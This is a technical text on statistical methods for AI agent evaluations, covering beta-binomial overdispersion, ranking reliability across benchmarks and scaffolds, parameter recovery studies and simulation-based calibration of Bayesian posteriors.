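METR's data contain repeated runs by many systems, so we can use them to check whether real agents behave like the invented one. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often all of a system's runs at a task had the same result, using 26 systems and 228 tasks. They then fitted success curves that depend only on how long a task takes humans, and calculated how often the results would all match if the runs were independent. They would match in about 60% of the sets of runs, compared with 83% in the real data.

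The predicted share of unanimous sets is already high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system. Eight independent runs that each have a 95% chance of success are unanimous 66% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the chance is 50%. The additional unanimous sets mean that the system nearly always solves or nearly always fails many tasks for which the curve predicts an intermediate chance.

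The gap between 60% and 83% doesn't show how much of this is specific to particular systems. Two tasks may both take a person an hour, yet one may need a tool that no agent uses well. Human time doesn't measure that difference in difficulty, so the difference adds to the gap even if all the systems find the same tasks hard.

For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a model in which each task has its own latent difficulty, which depends on human time, the family of similar tasks and the individual task. Capability and difficulty give a predicted chance of success, and the system's actual chance on that task is drawn from a Beta distribution around the prediction. In this model, ρ is the correlation between runs that remains after accounting for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian include ρ because capability and difficulty alone don't fully describe how the system and the task interact.

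The correlation reduces the weight of tasks with many runs. If ρ were 0.5, eight runs would count as about 1.8 independent ones and sixteen as about 1.9. But the model has a single ρ for all 26 systems, so a system whose success depends unusually strongly on the task gets the same reduction as the others, and its repeated runs still count for too much. Nguyen and Fithian point out that wrongly assuming independent runs does not necessarily make the success curves wrong. It more predictably makes the intervals too narrow.

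### Overdispersion in the GAIA study

Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern on GAIA, where the success rate on most tasks was either 0 or 1. GAIA has 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They tested four systems with ten repeats per task, and ran o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. The 11,650 results are unevenly divided among the systems, with over 4,600 each for o1 and o3-mini, 1,565 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 789 for GPT-4.5-preview.

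They compared three hierarchical models. Two of them have the same equation for the chance of success:

logit(p) = system + difficulty level + slope × reasoning effort + task

One of these models uses p directly in a binomial distribution. Another is beta-binomial and draws a separate success rate around p for each combination of system, task and effort level. The third, called the null model, is binomial and leaves out reasoning effort. The beta-binomial model did better than both binomial models on WAIC, the selection criterion in their workflow.

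The first two models otherwise have the same predictors and priors, so comparing them isolates the extra spread. This spread reflects more than some tasks being hard, since both models already include a task effect shared by all systems. It suggests that systems and effort settings differ in which tasks they can solve, or that something else affected all the runs at one setting together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations in general, which is sensible when there are repeated runs.

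The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues take the beta-binomial model's advantage over the null model as evidence that effort matters. But the null model both leaves out effort and ignores overdispersion, and ignoring overdispersion could by itself explain its worse performance. Comparing the two binomial models comes closer to testing effort, but they also differ in one prior, and both treat the repeated runs as more informative than they are. A clean test would compare beta-binomial models with and without effort, but the study doesn't include one without it.

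The estimated slopes in the beta-binomial model are better evidence. For o3-mini, the 95% intervals are above zero at all three difficulty levels. For o1, they are above zero for easy and medium tasks but not for hard ones. The other two systems ran at only one effort level, so their slopes contain no information about effort.

### Predicting long series from a few runs

A beta-binomial model can also predict how reliable a system would be over more runs than were observed, which matters to a user who needs the same task done correctly every day. In the invented dataset, raising each observed success rate to the power of 60 and averaging gives a 42% chance that a system succeeds 60 times out of 60 on a random task. This calculation assumes that a system with five successes in five runs on a task will never fail it. Under the fitted Beta(0.17, 0.17) distribution, the chance is only 24%.

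Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, generalise this approach to mixtures of up to four Beta distributions. A mixture can represent, for example, one group of tasks that a system almost always solves and another where its success rates vary widely. They fit the mixture by marginal maximum likelihood and choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters.

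The test used 104 pairs of a system and a benchmark, each with 80 recorded runs per task. The mixture was fitted to a small random subset of the runs, and its predictions were compared with estimates from all 80. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the predicted chance of 60 successes in 60 runs when the mixture is fitted to five runs per task.

| Data | Tasks per benchmark | Error from observed rates | Error from Beta mixture |
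|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 20 systems | 30 | 17.0 | 5.8 |
| Five more competitions, 4 systems | 30 to 53 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Graduate-level questions, 4 systems | 3,600 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The mixture does best with 3,600 questions, although the systems and the difficulty of the questions also differ between the rows. More tasks give a more precise estimate of the distribution of success rates, even with only five runs per task. The extra components contributed little, as BIC selected a single Beta distribution (the ordinary beta-binomial model) in 95% of all fits. Five runs per task can identify at most two components.

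The advantage disappears when there are enough runs to observe the quantity directly. With at least k runs per task, an analyst can estimate the chance of k successes in a row by calculating the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Tironi and colleagues found this method more accurate than the mixture in every comparison, and they recommend the mixture only for longer series and for intervals.

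With 30 tasks, the intervals are wide. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 95% intervals for 60 successes in a row averaged 30 percentage points wide with five runs per task. Across 20 systems and three measures of repeated success, all 60 intervals contained the estimate from the 80 runs. This is a lenient test because the intervals allow for a new selection of tasks, while the estimates come from the same 30 tasks.

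Tironi and colleagues also use the method to study prompts. Each wording of the prompt takes the place of a task, and the answers to different questions take the place of repeated runs. The fitted distribution describes how much the success rate changes with the wording. With 300 answers spread over 100 prompts on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the fitted distribution was off by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for an item response method that uses the same answers. However, the method treats all questions as equally hard for a given prompt. A version of the item response method that also uses the text of the prompts and questions did better on MMLU once there were 900 answers.

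### When more tasks do not help

Repeated runs can't replace new tasks, and even new tasks can't always replace new scaffolds or benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows this with results from HAL, the shared agent leaderboard. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 networks and 13 scaffolds. The same network at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two networks.

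For each benchmark, they divide the variation in the logit of success into variance components, one for each source. Networks, tasks and scaffolds have components of their own, and so does each pairing of them. The network-by-task component, for example, measures how much networks differ in which tasks they are good at. The reliability of a ranking of networks is then

N / (N + NT / t + NS / s + R / (t × s))

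where N is the variance between networks, NT the network-by-task component, NS the network-by-scaffold component, R the remaining variance, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but NS / s stays the same.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that reliability for networks ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. Using an unlimited number of tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, whose 300 tasks involve live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking of networks depends strongly on the scaffold.

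The results are very different if the goal is to rank complete systems, each consisting of a network and its scaffold. Differences between scaffolds are then part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, and adding tasks reduces all of the error. On the same data, the reliability for systems is between 0.935 and 0.994.

A second analysis combines all nine benchmarks. These are its estimates for the components that affect a ranking of networks:

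| Component | Standard deviation, in logits | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.78 | nothing, since this is the difference to be measured |
| Network by benchmark | 0.52 | more benchmarks |
| Network by scaffold | 0.36 | more scaffolds |
| Network by benchmark and scaffold | 0.55 | more benchmarks or scaffolds |
| Network by task | 0.88 | more tasks |

Squaring these values gives the variances. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability for networks would be 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.46. With nine benchmarks, it would be 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project similar values for a limited number of tasks, about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of 0.71, while the full set of runs cost more than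 $47,000.

The same estimates allow a rough comparison of the two 60-run designs for ranking systems on one benchmark. Twelve tasks with one run each would give a reliability of about 0.85. Running those tasks five times each would raise this to 0.92 at most, while running 60 tasks once each would give 0.97. The disadvantage of repeating runs instead of adding tasks looks smaller here than in the invented dataset because all the systems attempt the same tasks, so the tasks' shared difficulty doesn't affect the ranking.

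The estimates for scaffolds are the least certain, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and 11 of the 13 appear in just one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also calculate how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The results also depend on which networks are included, because closely matched networks are hard to rank even with a good benchmark.

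HAL also has too few repeated runs to estimate how much of the variation comes from chance within runs. Most combinations of network, scaffold and task have only one run, so a lucky run looks the same as a network that suits that task in that scaffold. The remaining variance, R, includes both effects, and its value of π²/3 comes from the logistic formula rather than the data. When Hardy and colleagues added a separate term for the combination, their reliability estimates barely changed. They recommend the term for studies with repeated runs, where it can separate the combination's effect from chance.

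## Parameter recovery and what a few runs can identify

An evaluator can use a parameter recovery study to find out, before the first run, that one run per task will not separate luck from skill specific to that task. The evaluator chooses values for the capabilities and difficulties, simulates results from them, fits the model to the simulated results and compares the estimates with the chosen values. This requires only computing time. If the estimates are poor even when the model is exactly right, real data of the same size are unlikely to give better ones.

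### Simulating the planned evaluation

Suppose an evaluator plans to run four agents five times each on 12 tasks and to fit a Rasch model. The study then has five steps:

1. Choose true values for the four capabilities and 12 difficulties, either by drawing them from the prior or by borrowing estimates from a similar evaluation.
2. Calculate each agent's chance of success at each task and draw five random results with that chance. The simulated table must have exactly the planned size, including any cells that will stay empty.
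3. Fit the model with the same priors, software and settings as for the real data.
4. Put the estimates and the true values on the same scale.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times and summarise the errors.

Step 4 is necessary because the zero of the Rasch scale is arbitrary. If the true capabilities of three systems are 0, 1 and 2 and the estimates are 3.1, 4.0 and 5.2, every raw error is at least 3, mostly because the two sets have different zeros. After subtracting each set's mean, the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the estimates are −1.0, −0.1 and 1.1, so the remaining errors are at most 0.1. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, so analysts often match the standard deviations of the two sets as well as their means.

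### Right order, wrong values

Four measures are common:

- Bias is the average error, where the error is the estimate minus the true value.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. For a single parameter, its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the true order. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
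- Coverage, here as for success rates, is the share of intervals that contain the true value.

A good result on one measure can go with a bad result on another. Here are five invented systems whose estimates are all half as far from zero as they should be:

| System | True capability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

The fitted model ranks the systems in the correct order, so the rank correlation is 1. Its errors for the strong and weak systems cancel, so the bias averaged over systems is 0. But the RMSE is 0.71, and for a task of difficulty 2 the model gives system E a 27% chance of success when its true chance is 50%. A prior that pools too strongly produces this pattern. These errors are harmless if the evaluator only wants to know which system is best, but they matter a great deal when judging whether system E can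 do a dangerous task.

Matching standard deviations in step 4 would hide the problem, because it would double all five estimates and make them exactly right. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, so an analyst who fits it should match only the means.

Estimates can also be quite accurate and still rank systems unreliably. If two systems are 0.1 logits apart and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.2, the estimates put them in the right order only 64% of the time.

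Coverage can mislead for a similar reason. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026), a paper on finding the hidden factors behind many measurements, defines coverage as an average over all the parameters of one kind in a simulated dataset. This average can match the nominal level even when no single parameter's coverage does. With five systems, coverage of 99% for four of them and 79% for the strongest averages 95%, and the strongest system is usually the one people care about. The paper also measures the average width of the intervals, which helps because very wide intervals can have excellent coverage and still be of no use to the evaluator.

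Measuring coverage also takes more simulated datasets than measuring RMSE. With 100 datasets, a coverage of 95% for one system has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With ten, the observed coverage cannot fall between 90% and 100%.

### Parameters that the data leave open

Some parameters stay uncertain because the planned data contain almost no information about them. Bayesian analysts can detect this with posterior contraction, which is 1 minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. It is 0 if the data have not reduced the variance and close to 1 if they have removed almost all of it.

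Suppose a task has a true discrimination of 1, and the prior on the logarithm of its discrimination has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two of the four agents are 1 logit above the task's difficulty and two are 1 logit below. Even if the evaluator knew the capabilities and the difficulty exactly, the contraction would be only about 50% with five runs per agent and 16% with one. With 100 agents and one run each, it would be 83%. An evaluator can't learn much about discrimination from four agents, which is another reason to prefer the Rasch model in small evaluations.

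Coverage would not reveal this. If the true discriminations are drawn from the prior and the posterior is nearly the same as the prior, the 95% intervals still contain the true value about 95% of the time, even though the runs added almost no information. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) reports contraction alongside recovery error for a similar reason. Its estimator recovered three parameters of a model of moving agents but did poorly on a fourth, which the simulated data could not identify.

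A plan can also fail to distinguish between models. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs, has only ten trials per person for each task. To check which candidate models can be distinguished with so few trials, the study simulates 25 ten-trial series from each model and counts how often the model that generated the data also fits best. An AI evaluator could do the same with the binomial and beta-binomial models. With one run per task and only one system, these two models fit every dataset equally well.

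### Choosing the numbers of tasks and runs

Recovery studies are most useful while the evaluator can still change the plan. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, and the smallest improvement that matters is 0.5 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 62%. Both versions will attempt the same tasks, so the Rasch model ranks them by number of successes. The evaluator simulates many evaluations with a true gap of 0.5 logits and counts how often the better version ranks higher.

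The table gives approximate answers and counts ties as half right. It assumes that the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit around the agents' capability. It also assumes that each version's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks have a standard deviation of 0.88 logits, which Hardy and colleagues estimated for networks on the HAL benchmarks.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per version | Better version ahead |
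|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 69% |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 82% |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 86% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 87% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 94% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 98% |
| 12 | unlimited | unlimited | 92% |

An evaluator can't be right 95% of the time with only 12 tasks, however many runs they do. If 120 runs per version are too expensive, the evaluation can't settle the question, and an evaluator who knows this in advance can decide to look only for larger improvements. These figures depend on the assumed value of 0.88, so a careful analyst would try several plausible values and choose a plan that works for all of them.

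### How many systems it takes to learn a difficulty

Placing systems that attempted different tasks on a common scale requires estimates of task difficulty, and the accuracy of those estimates depends most on the number of systems. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, studied this with simulated multiple-choice tests. They considered both the usual record of right and wrong answers and the probability that a network assigns to the correct option, which an evaluator can read directly for some networks. The probabilities contain more information because they distinguish a network that gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 from one that gives it 0.55, even though both answer correctly.

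Takayama and Shimizu drew capabilities from a standard normal distribution, discriminations uniformly between 0.5 and 2, and difficulties uniformly between −2 and 2. They simulated 100 datasets for each setting, with five results from every network on each question. In the basic setting of 100 networks and 100 questions, the probabilities gave the most accurate estimates of every parameter. They then varied the number of networks from 25 to 1,000, and separately the number of questions over the same range. The uncertainty about the questions' parameters fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of networks, so four times as many networks roughly halve it. The uncertainty about capability fell in the same way with the number of questions.

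They also found that adding 50 networks with probabilities to 100 networks with right-or-wrong answers improved the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. Adding networks with right-or-wrong answers to 100 with probabilities at first made the question parameters less accurate, because the method gives every result the same weight, however noisy. An agent that takes dozens of steps doesn't produce a probability of its final success, so most agent evaluations can't use probabilities to reduce the number of systems they need.

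Takayama and Shimizu note that asking the same network again reduces noise but doesn't add a new respondent. Their simulations cannot show how much this matters, because all five repeats are drawn independently given the network's capability and the question. In such data, five answers from each of 100 networks are about as informative about a question as single answers from 500 networks. Real systems also have their own strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. If these vary with a standard deviation of 1 logit, a difficulty estimated from 12 systems is typically off by about 0.3 logits, even with unlimited repeats.

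The choice of true values also made the simulated problem easier than the real one. When they fitted their model to MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, well below the smallest value in the simulations. Difficulty has no meaning when discrimination is zero, and its estimate is very unstable when discrimination is close to zero. If a system of capability 0 has a logit of −0.2 on a task, the task's difficulty is 0.2 if its discrimination is 1, but 10 if its discrimination is 0.02. A recovery study that leaves out tasks with discrimination at or near zero will make difficulties look easier to estimate than they are.

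The square-root rule is also less reliable for extrapolating from a large dataset to a small one. *Estimation of Rational Inattention–Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), an economics paper, reports parameter recovery at three sample sizes. For one parameter with a true value of 0.5, the RMSE was 0.080 with 200 observations. The rule would predict 0.16 with 50, but the simulated RMSE was 0.206. The spread of the estimates grew faster than the rule predicts, and the bias grew from 0.012 to 0.062. Simulating at the planned sample size avoids this error.

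### Small and clustered sets of systems

Benchmarks often test few systems on many questions, and the systems' capabilities may be skewed or clustered, for example when a benchmark covers a few frontier systems and many small ones. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how these conditions affect the estimates.

They took question parameters and capability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated tables of results under three common item response models. They then applied estimation tools from recent benchmark studies to each table: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they checked whether the computation was feasible, how well it scaled to larger tables, and how reliable the conclusions were about rankings, predicted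 performance and the questions themselves.

Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. They also found that estimators that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few systems or when capabilities are far from normally distributed. Unreliability is the greater concern in a small evaluation, since any of the tools can process a table of four agents and 12 tasks. An evaluator with so little data doesn't need a method built for speed, but a slower method can't add information that is missing from the data.

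Clusters of systems with similar capabilities can make a task's difficulty harder to estimate. Suppose 20 systems with known capabilities each attempt a task of difficulty 0 once. If half of the systems are at −2 and half at 2, the standard error of the difficulty is about 0.69 logits. If the capabilities follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, it is about 0.57. The clustered systems provide less information because nearly all the weak ones fail and nearly all the strong ones succeed, whether the difficulty is −0.5 or 0.5. In practice, the capabilities would also be uncertain, and a method that assumes they follow a bell curve would add further error.

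Choosing systems with a wide range of capabilities helps, but it doesn't replace having more systems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses 12 language models, selected to range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and fits an item response model by MCMC. Every benchmark passed all seven diagnostic checks. Passing is reassuring about the computation, but the checks don't measure how much can be learned from 12 systems. If each system answers a question once, the standard error of the question's difficulty is at least 0.58 logits before the prior has any influence. The paper also includes a leave-one-out analysis, which comes closer to showing whether the difficulties depend on which systems were included.

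### Simulating from a fitted model

An analyst who already has data can simulate from the fitted estimates, treating them as the true values, so that the simulated data resemble the real data. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* for 17 language models that graded pupils' short answers to science questions. Here each language model is a system, each pupil's answer is a task, and a system succeeds when it gives the same label as the experts. The statistical model is a Rasch model with an extra term that lets each system do better or worse on particular questions.

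Cong and colleagues fitted the model to two datasets, simulated ten new tables from each fit, refitted it to these tables and compared the results. They also ran a split-half check on the real data. To check the difficulty estimates, they divided the graders at random into two halves, fitted the model to each half and compared the two sets of estimates. To check the ability estimates, they divided the pupils' answers instead.

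| Correlation | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Grader ability, simulated recovery | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Grader ability, real split halves | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Answer difficulty, simulated recovery | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| Answer difficulty, real split halves | 0.791 | 0.786 |

The ability estimates are based on many answers, but each difficulty estimate is based on only 17 grades. The RMSE for difficulty was about 0.5 on both datasets, which is large for estimating how hard a particular answer is to grade. An evaluation with four agents would have much less data.

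The reported RMSE may also be too low, because Cong and colleagues matched the standard deviations of the estimates and true values as well as their means. After this matching, the RMSE depends only on the correlation and the spread of the true values, so it no longer reflects whether the estimates are too close together. They may be, because the fitting method penalises large difficulties in the same way as a standard normal prior. With 17 grades at a success rate near 50%, this penalty would pull each difficulty estimate about a fifth of the way towards the mean.

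Even the lower split-half correlations, those for difficulty, are higher than the simulation implies. If estimates from 17 graders have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, estimates from two separate sets of 17 should correlate with each other at about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.8. With half as many graders in each set, the correlation should drop to about 0.67, yet the real halves reached 0.79. This rough calculation suggests that the real graders agree on what is difficult more than the simulated ones do. Some graders belong to the same families of language models and may share mistakes, or the penalty may have made the simulated difficulties too similar. Running the same split-half check on the simulated tables would be a fairer comparison, and a clear gap would be a sign that the model is missing something.

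### The circularity objection

Because the same model generates the data and analyses them, successful recovery shows that the parameters can be learned when the model is true, but gives no evidence that the model is true. Some researchers claim more for their recovery studies. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of how travellers learn from experience, treats successful recovery as evidence that its cognitive assumptions hold on real data. Its 100 simulated datasets mirror the structure of the real data, but the simulated travellers follow the assumed learning rule by construction, so recovery would have been just as good even if no real traveller followed that rule.

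Recovery studies are informative even when they fail. If four agents and 12 tasks are too few to identify the discriminations, even in data that follow the two-parameter model exactly, there is no point in reporting discriminations from the real runs.

The objection is stronger when a recovery study is meant to show that one method is better than another. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, compared simple averages with a two-parameter item response model on data he generated from a two-parameter model. In one of four invented settings, eight security products face six types of attack, but not every product faces every type. A mediocre product faces only the three easiest attacks, while the best one faces mostly hard ones. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 for the averages and 1.00 for the item response model.

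Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks from 0.5 to 5 logits. The rank correlation for the averages fell as low as 0.24 when whether a result was missing depended on the task's difficulty, but never below 0.77 when results were missing at random. The item response model's rank correlation stayed at or above 0.993 throughout.

Kang responds to the charge of circularity by calling the design "not a tautology, but a correctly specified simulation". Both methods receive the same data, and only a simulation provides a true order to compare them with. He concedes that the design intentionally favours methods that can represent difficulty. He wanted to test whether averages fail when capability and difficulty are separate but the systems attempt different tasks. He doesn't claim that real evaluations follow a two-parameter model.

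This is a good defence of the result about averages. A system gets a higher average by attempting easier tasks, whatever formula links capability to success, so the failure doesn't depend on the two-parameter model. The reply is a weaker defence of the item response model's near-perfect scores, which show what the model can achieve when its assumptions hold. Kang accepts that real data with a result for every trial are still needed. His results also don't support his advice to use item response models whenever difficulties vary widely, because the averages did well in complete tables regardless of the difficulty gap.

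The simulations provide little evidence about evaluations with few runs, because Kang used between 100 and 1,000 independent trials for every combination of system and task. If the true success rate is 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 trials and about 22 points with five.

An analyst can make a recovery test less circular by generating data from models other than the one they plan to fit. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) does this for school tests, simulating answers from five response models and fitting four models to every dataset. Parameters from different models aren't directly comparable, so the study measures the distance between the estimated and true curves that link ability to the chance of success. It also varies the numbers of pupils and questions, because a flexible model may follow the true curve more closely than a simple one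 with thousands of pupils but less closely with a hundred.

For a small agent evaluation, the obvious alternative is a generator that correlates repeated runs of the same task. In the invented dataset of 12 tasks, this correlation is 0.75. At that level, nominal 95% intervals that treat all 60 runs as independent contain the true success rate only about two thirds of the time. A recovery study that simulated independent runs would have shown coverage close to 95%.

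## Simulation-based calibration and whether the posterior is computed correctly

A recovery study can give poor estimates because the planned data contain too little information or because the program computes the posterior incorrectly. Comparing one estimate with one true value can't show which is the cause. For example, suppose a system's true success rate is 0.5 and it happens to succeed in all five runs. With a uniform prior, the correct 95% interval extends from 0.54 to 0.996 and misses the true rate. A faulty program that ignores the results and returns the prior gives an interval of 0.025 to 0.975, which contains the true rate. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with an example in which only the incorrect code appears correct.

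Simulation-based calibration (SBC) draws a new true value from the prior for every simulated dataset because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, a correct posterior is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. Simulating many datasets from the same true value can make a correct posterior look wrong. For example, if the true success rate is 0.999, the correct interval after five runs never contains it, because even five successes give an upper limit of 0.996.

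### Why the ranks are uniform

Let θ be a parameter and y a dataset. The simulation draws a true value θ* from the prior p(θ) and then draws y from p(y | θ*). By the rules of probability, the probability of this pair can be written in two ways:

p(θ*) × p(y | θ*) = p(y) × p(θ* | y)

The right-hand side describes drawing the data y first and then drawing θ* from the posterior. So once y is known, the true value θ* is a random draw from the posterior. If the program adds L independent draws from the same posterior, all L + 1 values come from one distribution, and the true value is equally likely to fall in any position when they are sorted. Its rank, the number of the program's draws below it, therefore takes each value from 0 to L with probability 1 / (L + 1).

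Averaging both sides of the equation over all datasets gives another identity:

∫ p(θ | y) p(y) dy = p(θ)

Averaging the posteriors over datasets simulated from the prior gives back the prior. Talts and colleagues base SBC on this identity, but Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that an incorrect posterior can satisfy the identity without passing SBC, or pass SBC without satisfying the identity.

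For example, suppose a coding error swaps successes and failures. With a uniform prior and five runs, every number of successes from 0 to 5 is equally likely, so the swapped posteriors still average to the prior. But the program's draws tend to be low when the true rate is high, and vice versa. With nine draws, the true rate would have the lowest or highest rank in about 70% of simulations, instead of the 20% expected from a correct program.

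### The procedure for five runs

SBC has five steps:

1. Draw a true value for every parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the planned size from those values.
3. Fit the model and keep L independent posterior draws.
4. For each parameter, count the draws below the true value.
5. Repeat this N times and plot a histogram of the ranks for each parameter.

The simplest case has one system, one task and five runs, with a uniform prior on the chance of success. After S successes, the exact posterior is Beta(1 + S, 6 − S). In one simulation, the true chance might be 0.62 and the system might succeed four times, so the posterior is Beta(5, 2). Nine sorted draws from it might be 0.41, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.74, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.93. Three of them are below 0.62, so the rank is 3.

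With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, so 1,000 simulations should give about 100 of each. Each count has a standard deviation of 9.5, which gives a 95% range of roughly 81 to 119. Even when the program is correct, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten counts falls outside this range. Talts and colleagues draw a 99% band, here about 76 to 125, and recommend looking at the histogram's overall shape. The ranks also check interval coverage, because the true value should lie between the lowest and highest of the nine draws in 80% of simulations.

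Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an earlier version of this check in 2006. They calculated the share of the posterior below the true value, which should be uniform between 0 and 1, and converted it to a z-score for a statistical test. But with nine draws, this share is exactly 0 in a tenth of simulations and exactly 1 in another tenth, which makes the z-score infinite. When Talts and colleagues applied the method to a simple regression that their software was known to fit accurately, the histogram suggested serious errors that didn't exist. Replacing the shares with ranks removed this problem.

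### What the shape of the histogram means

| Ranks that occur too often | Usual explanation |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest (U shape) | The posteriors are too narrow on average, or successive draws are correlated |
| Middle (hump) | The posteriors are too wide on average |
| Low (slopes down) | The draws are too high |
| High (slopes up) | The draws are too low |

If a program reads every result twice, so that five runs count as ten, its posteriors will be too narrow, and the lowest and highest ranks would each occur about 150 times in 1,000 simulations. A prior that is too narrow in the program can have a similar effect. Talts and colleagues drew a regression slope from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with a standard deviation of 1, and the rank histogram was U-shaped.

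The shape suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Swapping successes and failures also produces a U-shaped histogram, even though the swapped posteriors are as wide as the correct ones on average. Modrák and colleagues explain that a failed check shows only that the simulator, the fitted model and the algorithm don't all agree, so the mistake could even be in the code that simulates the data.

### A program that ignores the data

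The faulty program from the opening example, which always returns the prior, would pass the check described so far. The true value and all nine draws come from the prior, so the true value's rank is uniform. Modrák and colleagues show that SBC can detect this error, which researchers had widely believed impossible, if the analyst also ranks a quantity that depends on the data.

They recommend using the likelihood of the whole dataset. The analyst calculates it at the true value and at each posterior draw, then ranks the results as before. If all five runs succeed, the likelihood is θ⁵, and the true success rate θ is probably high because high rates produce such datasets more often. If the nine draws mistakenly come from the prior, the true value has a higher likelihood than all of them in 40% of these cases, compared with 10% if they come from the correct posterior.

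Ranking by θ fails to reveal the errors because they cancel across datasets. The true value has the highest rank in 40% of datasets with five successes and the lowest rank in 40% of those with none, and combining these with the other datasets gives a flat histogram. Ranking by likelihood makes the errors add up, because the likelihood rises with θ in the first group and falls with θ in the second, so the true value ranks high in both.

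Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. When the program returned the prior, the likelihood revealed the error after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored one of the three observations, revealing the error took about 20 simulations. With 20 observations, ignoring one changed the posterior so little that the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored observation alone still revealed the error fairly quickly. An evaluator worried that the code might skip a task or a system can therefore rank the likelihood of that task's or system's results separately.

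Ranking quantities that combine several parameters can reveal errors in how those parameters vary together. Suppose a capability and a difficulty each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference, which determines the chance of success, then has a standard deviation of 0.45. An approximation that gets both standard deviations right but treats the two parameters as independent gives 1.41, about three times too large. Ranking the difference would reveal this error, which ranking the capability and the difficulty separately would miss.

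Modrák and colleagues suggest ranking all the parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities the analysis is meant to estimate. In a capability evaluation, these could include the gap between two systems or the number of tasks with a chance of success above 0.9. The true number of such tasks will often equal the number in some of the draws, and Modrák and colleagues break these ties at random. Each added quantity is another chance for a false alarm, so a longer list is not always better. Adding the logarithm of a parameter already on the list is unnecessary because it gives the same ranks.

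SBC is slow to detect some errors when it checks only the likelihood. In one case from a user forum, a formula for a set of ordered proportions had an exponent that was off by one. The estimates were only slightly biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the mistake. SBC detected it, but it did so much sooner when checking the smallest proportion and the prior density than when checking the likelihood.

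### Spreads between groups

In a hierarchical model, the spread between groups is the parameter most likely to be estimated incorrectly, because its joint posterior with the group values can be funnel-shaped and hard to sample. Talts and colleagues tested this on a well-known model with eight schools and one spread parameter, using 10,000 simulated datasets. The ranks of the spread were clearly not uniform with the centred form of the model, but were consistent with a correct posterior with the non-centred form and approximately independent draws.

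In their account of the centred form, the main text describes the sampled spreads as too small, but a figure caption describes them as too large. The caption is more plausible, because samplers tend to miss the narrow end of the funnel, where the spreads are small.

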